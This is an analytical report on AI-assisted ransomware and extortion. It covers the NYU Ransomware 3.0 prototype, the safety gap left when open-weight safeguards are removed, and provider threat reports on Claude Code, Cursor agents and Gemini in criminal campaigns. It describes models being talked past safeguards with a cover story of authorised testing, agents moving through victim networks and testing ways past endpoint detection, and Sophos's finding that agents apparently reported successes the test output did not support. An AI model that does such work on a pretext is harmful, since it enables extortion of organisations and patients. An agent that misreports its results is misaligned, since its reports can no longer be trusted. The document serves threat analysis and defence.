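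Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It later gave the model the rating. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model had by then found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. OpenAI has since given the same rating to both of its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol.

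AISI says the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating, particularly on the second criterion. Agreement from a government tester carries more weight than a company's account of its own model. But AISI's evidence comes from a single network, which the configuration mistake left less hardened than its designers intended. The test is less relevant to the first criterion, which concerns many real systems. Irregular's results are more relevant to that criterion, and GPT-6 Astra's failure on every elite challenge suggests that some targets were still too difficult for it.

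The rating measures what a model can do, not how likely a criminal is to use it, which depends on the safeguards and on who has access. A model could fall well short of "Critical" and still be very useful to a criminal, because most ransomware crime requires less capability. Affiliates usually look for companies with poor basic security, and Mythos Preview had already taken over a weakly defended network in April.

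### What the result means for real organisations

On the day AISI released the result, the NCSC published its interpretation, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC calls the result a significant step up but warns that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

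The NCSC's estimate for less well-protected organisations is more worrying. It considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that do not meet the government's security standards, but it does not say how large a proportion. It thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, though this helps only if somebody responds in time. It also thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and has advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes faster.

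This seems a fair reading of the evidence. The April result covered weak networks, and Zero Energy extends it to a stronger network under favourable conditions. The judgement about detection is harder to check because AISI had no defenders in the range.

Models have also broken into real systems without anyone intending it. In 2026, OpenAI models being evaluated with relaxed safeguards compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These cases are poor evidence of advanced skill, but they show that models can break into real systems when people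 are careless about security.

### The safety gap in open-weight models

Criminals can download open-weight models, unlike GPT-6.2 Astra, and remove the safeguards. How much they gain depends on what the models can do without those safeguards.

In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested five older models, all versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared the models as Meta had released them with copies from which they had removed the safeguards. The tests covered dangerous knowledge of biology rather than hacking. Multiple-choice questions measured how much a model knew, and open-ended requests measured how often it complied.

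The researchers multiplied the two results to get what they call effective dangerous capability. A model scores zero if it always refuses or knows nothing. The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores with and without safeguards.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, and each complies with 5% of dangerous requests while its safeguards are in place. Their scores on this measure are 2% and 4%, so they look about equally safe. If both comply with 95% of requests once the safeguards are gone, the scores rise to 38% and 76%. The gap between the scores with and without safeguards is 36 points for the small model and 72 for the large one, even though their safeguards worked equally well.

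In the tests, larger models answered more questions correctly, copies with their safeguards removed complied much more often, and the safety gap widened with model size. Removing the safeguards did not erase the larger models' knowledge. A developer that releases a more capable open-weight model therefore relies more on refusals that others can remove.

This supports the general worry about unrestricted models, but it doesn't show how well a model without safeguards would attack a network. The researchers used one kind of question to measure knowledge and another to measure compliance, so a high score doesn't mean the model answered the dangerous requests correctly. Besides knowledge, an intrusion requires an agent to make good decisions for hours, and a slight loss of reliability at each step could ruin a long attack. No one has published a comparable study of a recent open-weight model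 on a range like Zero Energy.

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a similar level of hacking ability during 2027. It bases this on AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the leading models by about four to six months, down from six to ten months in AISI's 2025 evaluations. Open-weight models could take longer than forecast. AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether they will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models have since made another jump.

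### From control of a network to a payment

The low cost of the Zero Energy runs suggests that the price of using a model would not stop many criminals. KBY Technologies draws the same conclusion from the median of $168. If, again using invented figures, one attack in ten on real networks succeeded and one victim in four paid, a criminal would need about 40 attempts for each payment, at a total model cost of around $6,700. Buying footholds in 40 networks from access brokers, at thousands of dollars each, would cost far more.

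A criminal would need more than money for the model. AISI's experts supplied the connection, a working set of tools and a precise goal, and they had a model that refused nothing. A criminal would have to obtain an equally capable unrestricted model, choose suitable victims and keep the attack going if defenders interfered. They would also have no test engineer to restart the run if a fix failed or a login stopped working halfway through.

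A successful run on Zero Energy also ends once the intruder controls the research computers, before the intruder has found the files that would hurt the company most, encrypted anything or persuaded anyone to pay. Those later stages need a different kind of test, such as the laboratory prototype Ransomware 3.0.

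## The laboratory prototype known as Ransomware 3.0

In the summer of 2025, a team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built a program to test whether a language model could run the last part of a ransomware attack with no human operator. The program carries plain-English instructions instead of finished attack code. It sends them to a model, which writes the code during the attack and decides which files to target. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) say they believe this is the first ransomware that a model directs from start to finish, although the program begins its work only after the break-in.

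### The set-up

The researchers wanted to know whether a model could get through every phase unaided, how good its decisions would be, and what traces it would leave. They assumed the attacker had already got the program onto the victim's machine, perhaps by hiding it in software the victim chose to install. They also assumed the program had an ordinary user's privileges and could reach a model over the network. They did not study gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, evading endpoint detection, or negotiating and collecting a ransom.

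The researchers tested the prototype on a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server, and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. For each machine, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files. Ten files in every set were sensitive, such as tax returns on the personal computer, access keys on the server, and safety settings on the controller.

The attack had four phases. First, the model surveyed the machine and listed its files. It then picked out the sensitive ones and tried to read them. Next, it chose whether to copy, encrypt or destroy those files, and wrote code to do so. Finally, it wrote a ransom note.

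The researchers fixed this order in advance, so the prototype is only weak evidence that a model can plan. Unlike OpenAI's Astra models on the Zero Energy range, the model did not have to plan the attack, though it could correct code that failed. It also had only three kinds of harm to choose from, and the researchers expected a particular choice for each machine: copying for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller. Both models they tested made the expected choice every time, except that one once chose copying as well as encryption on the server.

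The two models were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, open-weight models from OpenAI with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The researchers avoided hosted models because providers block requests related to ransomware and may suspend the account. The researchers did not alter the open-weight models or use known jailbreak techniques. The program gave the model one task at a time, so no single request described the whole attack. No classifier checked the requests, but the models still had their training to refuse harmful requests.

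### How well the models did

Both models listed about 98% of the files on the machines. They were less good at recognising which ones mattered.

| Machine | Sensitive files found, smaller model | Sensitive files found, larger model | Chosen files successfully attacked, smaller model | Chosen files successfully attacked, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% | 86% | 91% |
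| Company server | 72% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% | 93% | 100% |
| All three | 63% | 69% | 90% | 96% |

Some news reports gave a higher figure. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, for example, reports that the models flagged 63% to 96% of sensitive files. The 63% is the smaller model's average for finding sensitive files, while the 96% is the larger model's average for attacking files it had already chosen. If the larger model attacked sensitive files as reliably as the other files it chose, it attacked about two-thirds of all the sensitive files.

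The smaller model was poor at encryption. Its code ran successfully on the server in eight of ten attempts, but followed the intended encryption method correctly in only one of the eight. Raz and colleagues say a criminal could adjust the decryption tool to allow for most of the errors, but a few could make the encryption weak or the files unrecoverable. Victims can undo weak encryption without paying, and later victims have a reason not to pay a gang known to be unable to restore files. Since working ransomware is cheap, a criminal has little reason to let a small model write the encryption code.

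The larger model always encrypted correctly, but it often refused to read the sensitive files. It completed that step in only 10% of runs on the server, 20% on the personal computer and 40% on the controller, while the smaller model managed 90% to 100%. The refusals did not stop the attack, because the program moved on to the next task. In one run, the larger model declined to open the files because they might contain private information, then encrypted nine of the ten sensitive ones. Refusal training that works on some steps may therefore keep a victim's files private without preventing their encryption.

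A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers estimate would cost a criminal $0.70 using OpenAI's hosted GPT-5. They instead ran the open-weight models on their own equipment, which included two data-centre graphics cards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 3,000 times as many tokens, which gives some idea of how much smaller the prototype's job was.

### Sorting files and writing the demand

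The experiment is most useful as evidence of how well models can find valuable data, a task that Anthropic's list of blocked requests barely covers. Without any instructions about the particular victim, a 20-billion-parameter model that anyone can download found about three-quarters of the sensitive files on the two ordinary machines.

The test was easier than the real task, though. The models chose from a list of files, and many of the sensitive ones, such as a tax return or an export of passwords, had names that revealed their contents. Accuracy fell sharply on the controller, where the important files were often configuration files. Raz and colleagues suggest that a model might have to read such files to recognise them. A real company may also have hundreds of thousands of files with unhelpful names, and the most damaging one could be an ordinary-looking email.

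The score also counts only the sensitive files that a model found and does not penalize flagging harmless ones, so a model that flagged every file would score 100%. This hardly matters for encryption, but a criminal looking for material to threaten a company with would have to sort through the false alarms.

The evidence on ransom notes is weaker. The researchers judged the notes themselves and counted every one as a success. A typical note greeted the victim by name, listed the files and explained why they mattered. But in the detailed run, where the larger model had refused to read the files, the note was not personalised. The researchers expect personalised notes to make victims more likely to pay, but the experiment did not test this because nobody received one. The models also did not have to work out how much a victim could afford.

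### Code composed during the attack

The researchers' main claim is that a defender who captures Ransomware 3.0's harmful code from one attack cannot rely on finding it in the next. Antivirus products recognise much malware by comparing files with those from earlier attacks, but Ransomware 3.0 has its harmful code written afresh on each machine. The team never got the same code twice, even from identical instructions.

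Self-modifying malware is an old idea, as is using a language model to modify it. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes an earlier demonstration by the security company HYAS, in which a program that records keystrokes used ChatGPT to write some of its functions while it ran. *Threat Report H2 2025* (2025), by the Slovak security company ESET, summarises Google's findings on three other programs, none of them ransomware, that query a model during an attack. One was experimental. The other two stole documents or login details in real operations, and Ukraine's cyber response agency tentatively linked one of them to Russian state-aligned spies.

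Only part of the program changes between runs, which is an important limit on the claim. Anton Cherepanov, the ESET researcher who first analysed the prototype, pointed out in an ESET interview that the part requesting the code stays the same, so security products can be updated to flag it. The first victims would still have less protection than later ones. A criminal could also keep altering the fixed part, as criminals already do with ordinary malware.

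Newly generated code must still perform familiar actions, such as opening and overwriting files. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers, and none needed a new detection method. The company sells the products that detected them, and its customer data end in June 2025, before the prototype existed. Most of the 12 were also conventional malware written with AI help or delivered under an AI brand. The study is good evidence that such malware was rare in early 2025, but weak evidence about code generated during an attack.

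Raz and colleagues argue that their program would also be hard to detect by its behaviour. When they monitored a run on the server, they saw little disk or processor activity and very light network traffic, which they attribute to the program attacking only valuable files. But they monitored only a single run, with about ten files to encrypt. A gang that wants to shut down a logistics company has to encrypt far more files, which would probably produce more detectable activity.

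The researchers suggest that defenders watch who opens sensitive files, plant decoy files that no honest user would touch, and restrict which AI services a company's computers may connect to. They also want developers to train models to recognise abuse better. Restricting access to AI models would work well on a server or controller that doesn't need to connect to one, but would be harder in an office where staff use AI all day.

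Several of the same researchers later developed the decoy idea in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026). They hid identifying marks in the text of documents so that an AI provider could recognise a stolen document before its model processed it. In a trial against an attack modelled on the prototype, the provider's filter used the marks to block the upload before any encryption began. The method needs the provider's cooperation, so it would not stop an attack that used a privately run model, as the 2025 experiment did.

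### How the prototype became "PromptLock"

The NYU team started work in late July 2025 and finished its evaluation by the end of August, according to Washington Square News (2025), the university's student newspaper. Md Raz, the lead author, told CyberScoop that the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). VirusTotal checks suspicious files with many antivirus products and lets security companies search uploaded files. Raz said none of the major products detected the program.

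Cherepanov found the prototype while reviewing new uploads to VirusTotal, which is part of his job. ESET named it PromptLock and announced it on August 26 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The company knew nothing about its origin except that the upload came from the United States. In a press release the next day, ESET (2025) called PromptLock a proof of concept but said the threat was "very real". One clue that it was a proof of concept was the Bitcoin address for the ransom, which reportedly belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator, when a criminal who hoped to be paid would have used a different address.

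NYU's news listing dates its announcement of the study to August 28. On September 3, ESET added a note to its original post saying that the study's researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. By December, ESET was saying that the prototype and the samples matched.

Later accounts exaggerated the mistake. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* says ESET announced that it had discovered the ransomware "in the wild", meaning in real attacks. Raz said in a statement quoted by iTnews that the alarm showed such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". But ESET had said that it had not seen PromptLock in any attack and that the program was probably a demonstration or unfinished work. ESET did not know who had made it but had mostly identified it correctly, so the episode is poor evidence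 that the prototype could pass for a criminal product.

The upload also complicates the researchers' assurance that they released no usable ransomware, because copies reached other security companies. The university says the program doesn't work outside the laboratory. *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, from the software company Splunk, describes a test of one copy. The model responded so slowly on a modest test machine that Splunk's researchers had to submit the requests by hand, and the encryption code needed small corrections before it worked. A criminal with the same copy would have needed some skill to use it.

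### The missing parts of the attack

The $0.70 estimate leaves out the expensive parts of an attack, which are breaking into a company and taking control of its network. The prototype also ran without anyone trying to stop it. A security team that noticed the program and cut its connection to the model would have stopped any phase that still needed new code.

Nobody paid a ransom in the laboratory tests, either. A criminal with a thousand victims would have to answer their questions, restore files for those who paid and launder the money. Raz and colleagues expect automation to make small victims worth attacking because a gang would no longer need skilled staff for each one. This seems most plausible for home users and very small firms, where one person's account may hold everything of value and nobody watches for alerts. The criminal would still need a cheap way to get the program onto many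 machines.

The models in the experiment were much weaker than those of late 2026. GPT-OSS-120B worked through a fixed series of tasks on one machine, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra planned and carried out the takeover of a hardened network. Given AISI's estimate of how closely open-weight models follow the leading ones, a criminal can probably now download a considerably better model than either of those tested. A newer model would probably make fewer encryption errors and score higher on the controller. It is harder to predict whether it would refuse less often. The more capable of the two models refused more often, but two models from one developer are too few to show a trend.

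## What AI companies have reported about extortion by their own users

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report*, published in August 2025, describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations that summer and demand money for it. It also describes another customer who used Claude to write ransomware for sale.

### What a provider can see

The company that hosts a model can read the user's requests and the model's replies, which a victim's investigators normally cannot. The record is fuller if the user runs the model as an agent, because the model receives the result of each command before choosing the next. Anthropic could therefore follow parts of the break-ins.

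Providers can sometimes also identify which AI models a criminal product runs on. Google investigated a toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a privately run AI that could generate ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the toolkit in fact ran on several commercial models, including Google's Gemini.

A provider usually can't see whether a victim paid or what the criminal later did with the data. It also sees only the work done on its own model. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different models at different stages.

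The largest gap in these company reports is the users who are never caught. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found all of them, so the analysis leaves out anyone who evaded both, who may well be the more careful criminals. Because only detected accounts are counted, a rise in bans could mean more crime or better detection.

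### The extortion campaign known as GTG-2002

Anthropic calls the extortionist GTG-2002 and says the operation potentially affected at least 17 unnamed organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic's wording doesn't make it entirely clear how many lost data, but it describes records stolen from several, including a defence contractor and a financial institution.

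Like most ransomware crews, the criminal targeted whatever organisations they could break into. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems and picked out vulnerable ones. During the break-ins, it helped to obtain passwords, gain wider privileges and move between machines. It also disguised the criminal's tools to evade antivirus software, and suggested other disguises when the first ones failed. It then extracted and sorted thousands of records, including bank details and patient information.

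The criminal had given Claude a standing file of preferred methods, but Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's exact finances and number of employees, threatened trouble with the victim's industry regulators, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up plans that compared ways of making money from each theft, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data, or threatening the individuals named in it. The New York University prototype did not work out ransom amounts or draw up such plans.

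Anthropic says in one place that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid.

The criminal encrypted nothing, so this was data extortion without ransomware. That may have been a choice, since Anthropic's simulated example of one of Claude's summaries lists encrypting the whole network as something the attacker could now do.

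Claude Code was an ordinary commercial product with safeguards, not an unrestricted model. The criminal's instruction file included a cover story about authorised security testing, and Claude did the work. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused, so it isn't clear how much the safeguards slowed the criminal. In 2025, at least, a criminal could run a data extortion campaign without an unrestricted model.

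The remaining safeguards eventually ended the criminal's access. Anthropic says it found the case through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning that investigators went looking for abuse. No automatic alarm stopped the campaign before it reached 17 organisations. By contrast, when North Korean hackers tried to open four accounts from internet addresses already linked to them, Anthropic's automated checks banned two before they sent any requests, and the hackers abandoned the others. Such checks are likely to work better against known groups than against a newcomer with a plausible story.

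Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts, shared technical details with partners, and began building a classifier for this kind of activity and a second new detection method. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* notes that the company did not explain how the second method works. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether that method would catch a similar campaign sooner.

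### The ransomware seller who relied on Claude

The other customer, GTG-5004, was a ransomware seller based in Britain who had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, or $800 with a console for managing victims. A separate tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

Based on the requests, Anthropic concluded that the seller apparently could not write or debug the encryption or evasion features without Claude. The programs became more sophisticated as the seller kept prompting. Anthropic judged the finished ransomware capable but reported no sales figures or victims.

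The company banned the seller's account and added new ways to detect users who upload, alter or generate malware on its service. It does not say how it found the account.

The extortionist already knew enough about break-ins to write down detailed methods, so Claude mainly added scale by doing the slow work on many victims. The seller gained skills they lacked, which helped them a great deal personally but added less to the ransomware market as a whole. Working code was already cheap or free, and without Claude the seller might have bought someone else's code and resold it.

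Banning their accounts also affects the two differently. The extortionist loses the system that was doing much of the attack, at least until they open another account or switch to another model. The seller and any buyers still have the finished programs, though the seller may struggle to repair or update them.

### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters associates

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Several involve suspected associates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it. Anthropic tracks these associates together as GTG-50014.

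These thefts were much larger than those of 2025. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also broke into a company that supplies online software and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its business customers. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work in that operation. In another case, the attacker used a single stolen login token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

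The criminals also stole AI access from their victims. Companies connect their software to a hosted model with an API key, a code that identifies the account to be billed. The intruders took such keys and used them to run their own attacks, so the victim was billed and the attacks appeared under the victim's account in the provider's records. They used one key against other organisations for about three weeks, which suggests that this method hides the attackers fairly well.

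Another financially motivated criminal, GTG-50020, took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million, either through extortion or by selling the data. The same person then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Their stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed. Some of the attacks used an agentic offensive framework, which is software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion and is usually written for authorised security testing.

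Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that AI was making decisions about targets and how to profit from them. But in its 2026 report, it found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money, and that humans had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. More automation lets a criminal attack more organisations at lower cost, but it does not by itself make each attack worse.

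Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the ShinyHunters associates and contacted victims and authorities. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and attributes this partly to their stronger safeguards. However, Fable had been on public sale for only about two months by the end of August, and Anthropic could again report only what it had detected.

### Google and OpenAI

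Google can see more of some attacks than other model providers because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases and activity on Gemini. It describes attackers who broke in through compromised AI software and then tried to reach the wider network, in some cases to deploy ransomware or extort the owner.

Google's September report includes two completed thefts followed by extortion. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to release them. Others took source code and prompts from a company that generates media with AI. These cases show that a company's AI models can be worth a ransom, but not that the criminals used AI in the thefts.

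Google's November report is more about automation than extortion. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google found that automated attack tools succeed on their own but give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Those traces would be a greater risk to an extortionist who needs days inside a network to find the right files than to one who can copy everything in a few hours.

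OpenAI appears to have published nothing comparable to Anthropic's extortion cases. The examples in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include a romance scam and a Chinese influence operation. The closest case is in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), which describes banning accounts that were developing malware, including programs that steal passwords and features for avoiding detection. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a channel for those groups. Such tools could help in a ransomware attack, but OpenAI did not report one. The apparent lack of extortion cases may reflect what OpenAI's users do, what it catches or what it chooses to publish.

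### Motives for disclosure

AI companies choose which cases to publish and how to describe them. They want their models to look powerful and their enforcement to look effective, and a story about catching a dangerous user does both. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which accompanied the November report, also promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks.

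Briefly's *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware*, an excerpt from a press commentary, argues that Anthropic published its 2025 report to reassure people that it could control misuse, and perhaps to avoid regulation. It compares account bans to a game of "Whack-a-Mole". heise online's *Threat report*, however, remarks on how bluntly an AI company can describe the harm its own product does. A company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to announce that its product had helped to steal patients' records.

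The parts of these reports that embarrass the companies are the easiest to believe. Anthropic had access to the conversations in which Claude did the work, and it had little to gain from inventing a failure of its own safeguards. There is less evidence for its claim that one person with AI can match a criminal team. Anthropic did not compare the extortionist with a team, and it doesn't know how much the same person could have done without Claude. The claims about improved detection are the hardest to check.

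Anthropic withholds the victims' names, and the ransom notes and instructions it published in 2025 are simulations. The real material could expose victims or help other criminals, but without it readers have little to verify. The seller's case is easier to check because the advertisements were on forums that other researchers could visit. In 2026 Anthropic also published internet addresses that the ShinyHunters associates had used, which security companies can compare with their own records.

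Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of how much AI helps attackers are mostly compatible, although they seem to conflict. Two months after Anthropic described the British seller, OpenAI (2025) said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain novel offensive capability from its models. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion too, because it makes the product sound safer. In its 2026 report, Anthropic also found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers can still use methods that are new to them but already known to other criminals, as the seller did.

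In November 2026, Google said it had found the first fully automated attack. That claim should be treated with caution, because two months earlier Anthropic had described agents that worked for hours or days with minimal supervision, breaking into several organisations and stealing data. Whether Google's case was the first depends on how much human involvement "fully automated" allows.

None of these reports can establish how common AI-assisted extortion is. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Red Hot Cyber's *The Democratization of Cybercrime Has Arrived!* (2025) reports that analysts at the time thought few ransomware criminals relied on AI for everything, and that most used it for early development, deceiving people and getting into networks. The published cases probably overstate how capable the average criminal who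 uses AI is.

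## Material recovered from ransomware groups' own machines

Aur0ra (also spelled Aurora) is a Russian-speaking ransomware group that has been active since about April 2026. One of its affiliates left a home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files, open to the internet without a password. The security company CloudSEK (2026) found stolen login data sorted by victim in the directory, as well as a history of the affiliate's typed commands, chats with an AI coding assistant, and the ransomware itself.

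### What the records can show

A criminal's own computer can fill gaps in the AI companies' reports because it may hold work done with several developers' models, and sometimes evidence of payments. Anthropic did not say whether anyone had paid GTG-2002. For Aur0ra, CloudSEK recovered a key from the group's ransomware that opened the record of a completed ransom negotiation. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, identified two confirmed payments by victims and two more that probably came from other victims. CloudSEK is withholding the name of the victim who negotiated, so outsiders cannot tell whether an AI agent helped with that break-in.

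Some of this material matches public information. Four organisations in the affiliate's files later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site, where the group names victims and threatens to publish their data. The ransom note inside the recovered program was also identical to the group's known note. CloudSEK is therefore unlikely to have attributed the files to the wrong group.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from careless criminals. As the security company Sophos explains in *AI Security 2026* (2026), its best case was unusual because the criminals had left their work on a device that its analysts could examine. Criminals who protect or erase their files may be more skilled, in which case the recovered material understates what the best of them do with AI. On the other hand, criminals who never use an AI assistant leave no chat logs, so the logs can't show how many criminals manage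 without AI.

### A laboratory for testing malware

In May 2026, Sophos received alerts from an unfamiliar computer registered under one of its customers' accounts. Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* reports that the company's analysts found a laboratory there for testing whether malware could get past endpoint detection. The criminals had installed Sophos's product on one virtual machine to test against it, and that installation sent the alerts. A second virtual machine ran a competitor's product, and a third had no endpoint detection, for comparison.

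About a dozen AI agents worked in the laboratory through Cursor, a commercial coding assistant that can run models from several developers. One agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others, which tested the malware, set up machines or wrote documentation. The agents read articles published by security researchers, tried to reproduce the techniques, recorded the results and tried again. The operation produced nearly 80 malware modules, which tested more than 70 ways of avoiding detection.

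People directed the work throughout, defining the agents' roles, reviewing the results and refining the tools. Sophos concluded that AI mainly coordinated the work and supported the experiments, and it found no AI built into the finished malware. The criminals also had a program for mapping victims' networks that chose each step from a fixed list. An investigator who saw only its activity there could easily have mistaken it for an AI agent.

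At first the agents reported that most of the modules failed. After repeated revisions, they reported that nearly all of them succeeded, but the recorded test output did not support this. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, said that the company could not fully explain the discrepancy but that the models had probably made up some of the reported successes, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). A criminal who read only the agents' summaries would have overestimated the tools.

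Sophos sells one of the products the criminals were trying to beat, so it has an interest in finding that they failed. Outsiders would need the full test results to check that finding. The work could still have been useful to the criminals, since an affiliate needs only one method that works on a particular victim. Sophos says the same operator later stole data and deployed ransomware.

Speed may have been the larger benefit. Sophos estimates that the agents did weeks of work in days. Nobody ran the same tests by hand for comparison, but the estimate is plausible because the work was mostly rebuilding a program, running it and recording what happened. Other groups have used AI more simply. Leaked chats from a ransomware group called The Gentlemen show members using it to generate scripts, which is closer to how an ordinary programmer uses a chatbot.

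### People and agents in the Aur0ra attacks

In June, Sophos did not name the group behind the laboratory, but by November it had linked the evasion testing to Aur0ra, which it calls GOLD OGRE. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports that Sophos is highly confident that the group used AI to test its tools and then gave its associates similar technology for attacks.

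People controlled the break-in and the deployment of the ransomware. They gave the agents a stolen login or an existing connection into the victim's network, a target and a goal. The agents then mapped the network, searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further direction. In some networks, the agents gained control of the domain, the system that manages a company's accounts and computers.

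In one Aur0ra attack, people handled the break-in using persuasion and some nerve but little technical skill. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the criminals, whose attack Black Hills Information Security investigated, flooded employees with email, then phoned them posing as the IT help desk and obtained remote access.

Aur0ra gave the agents the more technical work of turning a foothold into control of a network, which affiliates have often lacked the skill to do. It is unknown why the criminals kept the final step, deploying the ransomware, for themselves. They may have seen little to gain from delegating it, since it takes little time once an intruder controls the network, and a mistake at that point could alert the victim or ruin the files. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes another attack in which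 people and agents shared the work.

The operators also supervised the agents. One told an agent to abandon a conspicuous approach and look for quieter ones. Another asked for the location of the victim's backup servers, because a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay. Neither operator needed to explain how to do the work, but both had to know what to ask for.

The agents made many mistakes. Gambit Security, a Tel Aviv company, reviewed 28 chat sessions between Aur0ra's hackers and a Cursor agent, according to Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that Gambit found most commands did not achieve their objective on the first attempt. Some worked after several rounds of changes, but others never did, and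 the criminals got only a report of what the agent had tried.

An agent can try again with little effort, so a high rate of initial failure need not stop an attack. But each failed attempt can set off an alert, which gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. Human intruders' commands often fail too, and without a comparable figure for them, Gambit's finding doesn't show that the agent did worse than a person would have. Some of the failures had causes outside the model, including one that CloudSEK traced to a fault in the affiliate's own network settings.

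OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* identifies the model in Gambit's logs as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and likens the operator to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call. This comparison probably overstates the model's ability and understates the operator's. The affiliate whose files CloudSEK examined had a repeatable method for taking over networks and a private collection of custom tools. The model was also well behind the best models of the time. In the month the sessions began, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a whole simulated company network.

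### How many organisations Aur0ra attacked

Four investigations of Aur0ra produced different numbers, mostly because they counted different things.

| Counted by | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | Organisations that one affiliate compromised between April and July 2026 | More than 20, in nine countries |
| CloudSEK | Those where the affiliate controlled the domain or could operate a machine directly | 17 |
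| CloudSEK | Those that later appeared on the leak site | 4 |
| Gambit Security, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | Organisations against which the operator used a Cursor agent in April and May | 10 |
| Gambit Security, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | Targets in a second group of attacks, linked to Aur0ra with medium confidence | 8 |
| Reuters | Companies that hackers broke into with Cursor's help | At least 7 |
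| Sophos, reported by Markovic | Victims whose domains the agents could manage and whom Aur0ra later named | 3 |

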